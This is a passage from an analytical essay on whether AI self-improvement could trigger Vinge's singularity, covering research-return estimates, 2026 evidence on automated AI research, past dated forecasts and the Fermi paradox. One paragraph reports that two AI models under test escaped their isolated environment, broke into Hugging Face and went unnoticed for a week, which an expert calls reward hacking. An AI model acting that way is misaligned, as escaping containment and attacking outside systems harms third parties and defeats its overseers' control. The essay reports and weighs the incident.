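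Chalmers also makes a weaker claim that is harder to refute. The thesis needs to hold only for enough generations to produce machines far more intelligent than people, and even a limited gain in intelligence would matter a great deal if the machines also became much faster. He concedes that the argument depends on the units, because improvement by a constant percentage on one scale is improvement by a constant amount on a logarithmic one. Estimating p therefore requires a unit with some independent meaning.

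### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues for falling returns mainly by comparing research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Moore's Law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept putting more people and money into it, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers won't escape this decline, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

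The reply is that new ideas getting harder to find doesn't alone make the loop run down, since the researchers are improving too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers, and so on.

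| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down in the first and reaches infinity after eight months in the second. The dividing line is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

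Forethought, a research organisation, measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same computers can do twice as much intellectual work. The loop accelerates if r is above 1, which is the same condition as p above 1.

Thorstad's own example looks different on this measure. Over 43 years of Moore's Law, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while effort rose eighteenfold, or only about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought estimates similar values of r for computer hardware, between 5 and 7, but warns that they may be too high. If chips had been designing chips, and a chip with twice the capacity had done twice as much design, the loop would easily have kept speeding up.

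Thorstad denies the second "if". The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

This is his best argument, but it proves less than it seems to. Chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This objection doesn't apply to weather forecasting. The loop also depends on research getting done, however intelligence scores change. Doubling the number of equally able researchers can nearly double the work done if they don't get in each other's way. But more copies of the same mind won't necessarily produce a better kind of mind, and a loop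 that added only copies and speed might stop at Vinge's weak superhumanity.

### What the software data show

Chip factories take years to build, so an explosion would happen fastest through software alone, with AI systems improving their own algorithms, training methods and data on a fixed stock of computers. Forethought collected estimates of r, most of them from the research group Epoch, for several kinds of software.

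| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but none is precise. The plausible range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by 7 per cent growth in the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates, a crude measure of research.

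Forethought then raises the figures to a range of about 1 to 4, because better training combines with other improvements and because new abilities matter as well as efficiency. It next lowers them to between 0.5 and 2, because people made the historical gains while their computers were rapidly getting more powerful. Each adjustment is a judgement and is large enough to move the answer across the threshold.

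Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, break the returns into parts. In their model, software S improves at a rate proportional to

S^(1 + λα − β).

β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ adjusts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and α is the contribution of thinking as opposed to experiments. The whole exponent is p, and r is λα/β. For example, if λα is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1.

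Their median estimate of r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That is far less certain than Good's "unquestionably", but it is also far from a refutation. Solomonoff would have raised λ. He thought that one mind with the knowledge of two experts would achieve far more than two experts working together, because people can share only what they can put into words.

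### Individuals and civilizations

Ted Chiang, who writes stories about superhuman minds, doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. In his 2021 New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", he argued that the idea of programs designing ever better versions of themselves rests on assumptions that don't hold up, according to Olsen in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang thinks that civilization improves itself collectively but that no single mind does so alone, according to a reply called *Until Its Time Comes*.

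Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, fit his view of individuals. A good compiler can compile itself, and the new copy will run faster, but doing it again gives you the same program. Further improvement has to come from a new idea, and people get new ideas largely from other people, living and dead.

Forethought's scenario avoids much of this objection because it involves many copies of a system rather than a lone machine. A company that can train a leading system can then use the same computers to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Forethought expects the number to reach millions. They could read everything people have written and build on each other's results, which is much of what a civilization does. But they may lack a civilization's variety, since a million copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. Each copy may also need a lot of computing at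 first. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Experiments take computers and time

Even millions of tireless researchers have to test their ideas. Thorstad notes that speeding up nine-tenths of a process without limit makes the whole process only ten times faster if the other tenth stays the same. In AI research, the part that doesn't speed up is likely to be experiments, which have to share a fixed stock of chips.

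Forethought answers that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small trials. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better researchers would also waste less computing power by catching mistakes beforehand and stopping a run once the result is clear.

How much this helps depends on whether thought can substitute for experiment. Davidson and Houlden assume that it can, up to a point, so that with computing fixed, more thinking always produces more research, though at a declining rate. If α is 0.5, and ignoring duplicated work, a millionfold increase in thinking yields a thousandfold increase in research. If thinking can't replace experiments, just as extra cooks can't replace ovens, research reaches a ceiling, beyond which extra researchers only wait longer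 to run experiments. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumption is important, and note that two sceptics, Erdil and Barnett, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Training takes time as well as chips, often several months for a leading model. If every generation always took three months, there would be four generations a year and no finite-time singularity, however good each generation was. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency could make the next run a third as long and still leave a factor of ten for a more powerful system. That should work for a while, although each generation would improve less. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

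Physical limits are a problem for self-improving intelligence only if they are close. Thorstad points out that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently brought humans near the limit of possible intelligence. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after full automation, and they call this a massive uncertainty.

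They combine their guesses to estimate how much progress, measured against recent rates, an AI company could make in a short time after automating all its research.

| Progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Part of this comes from the initial jump in speed, which they estimate at about eightfold. That jump would happen even if the loop then ran down. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows at every step, but the software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

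### The evidence of 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so nobody independent has confirmed the figure.

The index also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks applies here. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger. But the calculation shows how the index can rise steeply even though, as Anthropic also found, AI has not produced a sustained twofold acceleration.

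Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90 per cent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by a hundred. Most of the acceleration would come as the last tenth of the work is automated, so the lack of acceleration in 2026 is weak evidence about what full automation would do.

In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim too rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the system is useful, but the need for human supervision still limits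 the pace of the work.

Outsiders have been less impressed. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading counts against the view that the loop is already accelerating, but he is one sceptic interpreting one company's results, and a system can save researchers time without scoring higher on a test. Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September, described the feedback from AI into AI research as "not currently strong enough", though their judgement covers a period in which people still did a large part of the work.

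The most direct independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished conference papers, so that the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the two results and rejected both. Two cases, judged by people who had already answered the questions their own way, can't establish a failure rate. But they suggest that the remaining difficulty lies less in writing and running code than in deciding what to try and recognising what counts as an answer. If so, automating more engineering will raise the index without removing the bottleneck.

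### How to measure p

None of this evidence gives a value for p, because people, chips and AI systems all contributed to the progress and all three were growing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the existing data are weak, the models built on them are badly specified, and targeted experiments are the best way forward.

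In the basic equation, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. That is 1.41 times as long if p is 0.5 and 0.71 times if p is 1.5. Measuring the time between successive doublings, with the computers fixed and no people doing the research, would therefore settle whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down.

A laboratory could give two groups of AI agents the same number of chips and have both try to reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given standard, tested on unpublished problems. One group would keep the same AI researchers throughout. The other would replace its researchers with each improved model as soon as it was ready. The first group should slow down as the easy ideas ran out, which would show how quickly the problem gets harder. If each doubling of training efficiency took the second group less time than the last, p would be above 1, at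 least over that range.

The experiment would have to run through several doublings, because after one year the three curves in the first table are at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and ordinary noise could hide the difference. It would have to measure new abilities as well as efficiency, or it would miss much of what makes one model better than another. Small models are the safest to start with, but the results might not hold for the largest systems. Repeating the test at full scale would start the self-improvement loop that the experimenters wanted to learn about.

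## How the dated forecasts have fared

People have predicted dates for the singularity and similar runaway processes for decades, and some of those dates have passed, though nobody has yet measured whether self-improvement speeds up. Four of the best-known forecasts stood as follows in December 2026.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026 | A curve fitted to past population | Wrong |
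| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, within the twentieth century | His own judgement | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | The trend in computer hardware | Open until the end of 2030 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level machines by about 2029, and a merging of human and machine intelligence by about 2045 | Accelerating returns | Neither date reached |

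Good called his forecast "more probable than not", which may mean only just above a half, so perhaps he lost something close to an even bet. The forecast still had seven years to run when Vinge quoted it in 1993, and Vinge's own window opened four years after Good's deadline. Kurzweil's two dates, as Shivam gives them in *AI singularity explained*, are still three and nineteen years away. Von Foerster forecast a specific day, and although his forecast concerns people instead of machines, it has the same mathematical form as the runaway.

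### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster studied feedback in machines and living things, a field called cybernetics. In most species, crowding slows population growth because animals compete for food. He and two colleagues argued in the journal Science that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate on better technology, which supports a still larger population. So they let the growth rate rise with population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates that ran from the time of Christ to 1958:

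N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people alive in year t, and 13 November is 0.87 of the way through 2026. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves. This corresponds to a p of about 2 in the basic equation for self-improvement.

For the start of 2020, 6.87 years before the forecast date, the formula gives a population of 26.6 billion (179 billion divided by 6.87^0.99, or 6.74), more than three times the real figure.

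| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The three allowed an error of 5.5 years either way on their date. But even with the date moved 5.5 years later and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives a population for 2020 that is too high, at about 15 billion.

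Writers disagree about when world population stopped matching the formula. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says it was on track through 1973. Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, says population was still ahead in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the failure to around 2000. Most of the disagreement disappears if you separate the growth rate from the number of people. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 14 per cent in 2020. Growth dropped below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but by then population was about 13 per cent above the formula's prediction, and it stayed above it until the mid-1990s.

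*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to the formula's lack of any limit on resources. But food per person rose over the period, so a food shortage doesn't explain the failure. Families became smaller, with women having about five children on average in 1960 and slightly over two now. Von Foerster had wanted this, and he and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children. Time magazine (1960) explained that he didn't really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

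Alexander (2019), in *1960*, connects the failure to the singularity. For most of history, more people meant more inventors, more inventors meant better technology, and better technology fed more people. When population growth slowed, better technology no longer led to more inventors, and the loop broke. Alexander adds that AI might restore it, because money could then buy researchers directly.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculated that Charlemagne could have used its population formula to predict that date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula's predictions had become steadily more precise for a thousand years, with no sign that they would fail. They began to fail about fifteen years after the paper was published, because of a change in how people lived that the equation did not include. Forecasts that extend a much shorter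 curve of AI progress run the same risk.

### Is it here already?

Vinge's forecast window has four years left, and some people think the singularity has already happened. His account suggests three tests of that claim: whether machines surpass people in all areas, whether machines drive progress, and whether events are beyond human control.

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, at which a system should succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the system itself works. According to Shivam, the figure rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours in early 2026, a roughly 180-fold increase in two years.

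The measure then began to run out of long tasks. The version METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. In May, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above that length.

Equal ratios on this scale aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on those 228 tasks. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length makes little difference to how hard it is for AI systems. The early rise in the curve from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than the later rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

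The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. Epoch lists the best score as 125.8 in March 2023, for OpenAI's GPT-4, and 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. The index is good for comparing systems and for seeing whether the pace of improvement has changed. It doesn't mark a human level, so we can't use it to judge whether machines have passed us.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has the opposite limitation, because its scale ends at 100 per cent. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and had then solved the only one still unsolved by any AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate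 good systems from better ones. Very few people could solve any of these problems, but a computer can check each answer, which makes it easier to train a system on that kind of work.

AI systems do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The researchers also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

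So machines don't exceed people at everything. A machine could start an intelligence explosion even if it were poor at judging philosophy. But designing useful evaluations is part of AI research, and a machine that couldn't do this would still need people to do it.

### Who is driving?

The figures are lower for ordinary work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a follow-up to its September post, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own.

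| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this kind of data as proof that forecasters have relied on misleading benchmarks. In the spring, METR had put the best time horizon at 16 hours or more, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam adds that the length of tasks agents complete 80 per cent of the time has grown much more slowly than the forecasts require.

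He seems to be right about the 80 per cent horizon, but the result depends heavily on the percentage chosen. If we assume, as METR does, that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks double in length, and treat OpenAI's two groups as tasks of three and six hours, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 55 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. The agents quickly became able to do longer tasks, but their reliability on short ones improved slowly. The 80 per cent figures are extrapolated a long way from tasks of several hours, so I wouldn't rely on their exact values.

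Anthropic said in September that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration of its research. METR, which worked with the company's internal data from mid-August to late October, came close to finding one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for about 40 per cent of the current pace, and the other 60 per cent would have come from people and computers anyway.

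These estimates are hard to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In addition, the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions. This evidence suggests that AI speeds up AI research considerably, but people still lead it.

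The worst loss of control so far came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) points out that nobody intervened for a week because nobody knew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, called the behaviour reward hacking, since the models were still pursuing the score that people had set them. People lost control of a test for several days, which is alarming, but they still controlled where the technology was going.

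The same month, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies signed a statement that is more relevant to Vinge's forecast. They asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research outpaces the institutions that follow it. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Vinge expected competition to take this decision away from people in the same way, before any machine did, though the signatories evidently thought that governments could still act.

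### Altman's announcement

In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as expecting it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

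Altman had said something similar a year before. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* recalls his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote that "the takeoff has started". He also forecast that AI systems would produce novel insights in 2026, which the year's mathematical results seem to bear out, and that robots doing physical tasks would be commonplace by 2027. But he described only a "larval version" of self-improvement, which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

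The computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked whether the singularity had arrived, answered, "No, and nor does Altman". He was referring to Altman's expectation that AI would do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a strong objection because it relies on Altman's own forecasts, which contradict his announcement. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Vinge drew the same distinction between von Neumann's idea and his own.

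Nick Bostrom was less dismissive. He compared the transition to falling into a large black hole, where you can cross the point of no return without noticing anything. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that working with current systems is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the systems don't keep learning from their work. If the black hole comparison holds, people's failure to notice the transition doesn't refute Altman, but he couldn't tell from inside that it had happened either.

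The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything", but this seems beside the point, since Good's loop requires only a machine that is good at design and somebody who asks it for a better machine. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, made the fair complaint that none of the executives had defined what they were claiming.

A shared definition wouldn't have settled everything, though. TechCentral asked two South African experts, and both took self-improvement as the test. Steven Boykey Sidley thought that AI had passed it, because Claude would soon design and write the next Claude. Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science, thought that it hadn't. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman and cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

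The case for Altman's view has grown stronger since July. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists the announcements of a single week in November. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation within five hours of each other. If the proofs survive checking, they show extraordinary ability in mathematics. They would be weaker evidence that machines choose the direction of research, since a mathematician was working with Claude on the first.

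Vinge wrote in 1993 that as the singularity approached, it would loom larger over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace", though it might still come as a great surprise. Executives talking about the singularity on podcasts is consistent with the first half of that prediction, but they might also talk about it because the word has become good advertising.

### What forecasters expect

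In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. People often quote those years without the condition, but an 80 per cent chance of arrival, with half of it falling by 2050, amounts to a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

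In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers using two versions of nearly the same question: when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many of these dates reflect the wording of the question at least as much as any settled view of the future.

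Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses lists of concrete tests.

| Source | Asked in | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, which includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
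| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

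Much of the spread comes from these definitions. A system could pass a fixed list of tests and still be a poor replacement for a good lawyer. None of the questions is about Vinge's singularity, which requires minds that drive progress beyond what people can follow. Such minds might arrive well after machines can do every job, or before then if the machines are good enough at research.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gets earlier dates because it models AI speeding up AI research. Its 2025 scenario put superhuman AI in late 2027. METR's November report made at least one member of the group more worried. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes Eli Lifland as very worried that humanity may lose control of its future within three to twelve months. He gave no probability, so this can't be treated as a median forecast.

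Others had underestimated the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Naam, writing two weeks later, looked at work inside OpenAI and Google and drew the opposite conclusion. They disagree largely about whether gains on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to the rest of research, and nobody yet has the data to tell.

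The Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI had been beating its experts' expectations on benchmarks, and concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress considerably. That is a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, though experts can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be about right on when AI will replace professionals.

There is also reason to distrust dated forecasts in general. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford, and Kaj Sotala reviewed 257 past predictions about AI and found 95 that gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found little difference between experts' dates and non-experts', or between current dates and those that had already failed.

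The middle of Vinge's window was about 24 years away when he announced it. The experts' 2050 was 24 years away in 2026, and the researchers' 2047 was 24 years away in 2023. Perhaps people choose a date about 24 years away when they expect something to happen but can't see how. Such a forecast could still be right, because if human-level machines ever arrive, they will have been 24 years away at some point. The Metaculus and AI Futures Project forecasts don't fit the pattern, since their dates are only a few years away.

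### What to watch before 2031

Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030, and we can't predict what we will see by then just by extending the curves, because the result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the 16-hour horizon of spring 2026 doubles every four months, it will reach about 150 working years. If it doubles every seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, it will reach a little over two. A system that could do two years of one person's work would be as useful as an excellent employee, while one that could do 150 years of work might replace a research department.

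Some observations would be more informative than another benchmark record.

| Question | For Vinge | Against him |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if people step back from AI research for six months? | Progress continues at full speed | It stalls or wanders |
| Can AI choose good research questions? | Experts prefer its choices to their own | They still reject most of them |
| Does improvement continue to accelerate on a fixed stock of computers? | Each doubling comes sooner than the last | Each takes longer |
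| Can specialists explain the most important new results? | They fall further behind every year | They catch up within months |
| Can governments or companies halt the work? | They try and fail | They try and succeed |

The first row would be the most convincing, because it separates a machine that drives progress from one that helps people drive it. A company could run a small version now by letting its agents plan and carry out a project without human direction, then comparing the result with an ordinary team's.

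A successful halt in 2028 would refute Vinge's claim about competition but not settle whether the singularity could have happened. More announcements from chief executives would be very weak evidence either way. Another escape like the one in July would also be very weak evidence, unless the system had chosen its own goal or people couldn't shut it down.

If superhuman minds first appear in 2034, Vinge's 2030 deadline will have been wrong by four years, but most of his argument will survive. His argument would be weakened more if, in 2031, computers were far more powerful than brains and hundreds of thousands of AI researchers were at work inside AI companies, but people were still deciding what all of them should do. Inadequate hardware could not then explain the failure, and the obvious explanation to try would be the one Vinge gave in 2003, that people had failed to organise the parts.

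## Does the silence of the sky favour transcendence over its rivals?

People who expect the singularity soon can also cite the apparent emptiness of the sky, which is evidence independent of benchmarks and chief executives' announcements. We would expect an empty sky if civilizations transcend, but we would expect it equally if no other civilization had ever existed. So we have to compare transcendence with the other explanations.

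Suppose, for illustration, that before anyone searched the sky you thought there was a 40 per cent chance that civilizations are very rare, a 10 per cent chance that they are common but destroy themselves, a 10 per cent chance that they are common but transcend, and a 40 per cent chance that they are common and spread visibly. To apply Bayes' rule, you multiply each figure by the chance of a silent sky if that possibility is true, then rescale the results so that they total 100 per cent.

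| Explanation | Before looking | Chance of silence if true | Product | After looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations are rare | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 67% |
| They destroy themselves | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 17% |
| They transcend | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 17% |
| They spread visibly | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The silence supports transcendence, raising its probability from 10 per cent to about 17, but only by ruling out visible expansion. This raises the probability of rarity in the same proportion, so rarity remains four times as likely as transcendence. Someone who started with 40 per cent for transcendence and 10 for rarity would end up at 67 per cent for transcendence, but would prefer it to rarity only because of those starting probabilities.

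### One exception is enough

The table assumes that every civilization would vanish, which favours transcendence. The non-exclusivity objection is that an explanation of the silence must hold for every civilization, since even one exception would be visible to us. In *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a million civilizations that differ from each other more than kangaroos differ from squid. He writes that "it would only take one" spreading across a billion light years for us to have noticed.

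If each of 1,000 civilizations independently has a 1 per cent chance of staying visible, the chance that none stays visible is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If the table uses that figure for both transcendence and self-destruction, the probability of rarity is above 99.99 per cent.

| Number of civilizations | Chance of silence if each has a 1% chance of staying visible | Individual chance that would make silence a coin toss |
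|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.00007% |

Transcendence does well if there were only ten civilizations, but then their rarity already explains most of the silence.

A defender can reply that the civilizations' fates aren't independent. If physics or competition forces the same outcome on all of them, it doesn't matter how different they are.

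*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) describes one physical mechanism of this kind. Creating "baby universes" with unlimited matter and energy might be fairly easy, but through a process so violent that it reliably stops ordinary colonists from leaving the area. This would effectively be transcendence and would explain the silence very well, but nobody knows whether it is possible.

A small danger that never goes away could also explain the silence. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, considers a civilization that any of a million people could end, where each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so. The yearly risk is then about one in a thousand. Half of such civilizations are gone after about 700 years, and after 56,000 years only one in 10²⁴ survives, where 10²⁴ is roughly the number of stars in the visible universe. The same arithmetic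 would apply to transcendence if a civilization had a small chance each year of turning inward and could never turn back. But the explanation only works if the risk stays constant. If a civilization needs 1,000 years to found colonies that can survive without the home planet, 37 per cent will last long enough to do so.

In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue that exponential expansion may be unsustainable for any civilization, as it appears to be for ours. This would explain why we see no fast-growing civilizations, but one that spread slowly would still have had billions of years to reach us.

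As for competition, *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that natural selection on a cosmic scale might wipe out species that advertise themselves, leaving only discreet ones, whatever they had originally wanted. This is a neat answer to non-exclusivity, but it explains the silence by hiding rather than transcendence, and it requires hunters to destroy the conspicuous species. Hanson asks why such hunters wouldn't also settle the systems they visited, which would give them more hunters and deny resources to their rivals.

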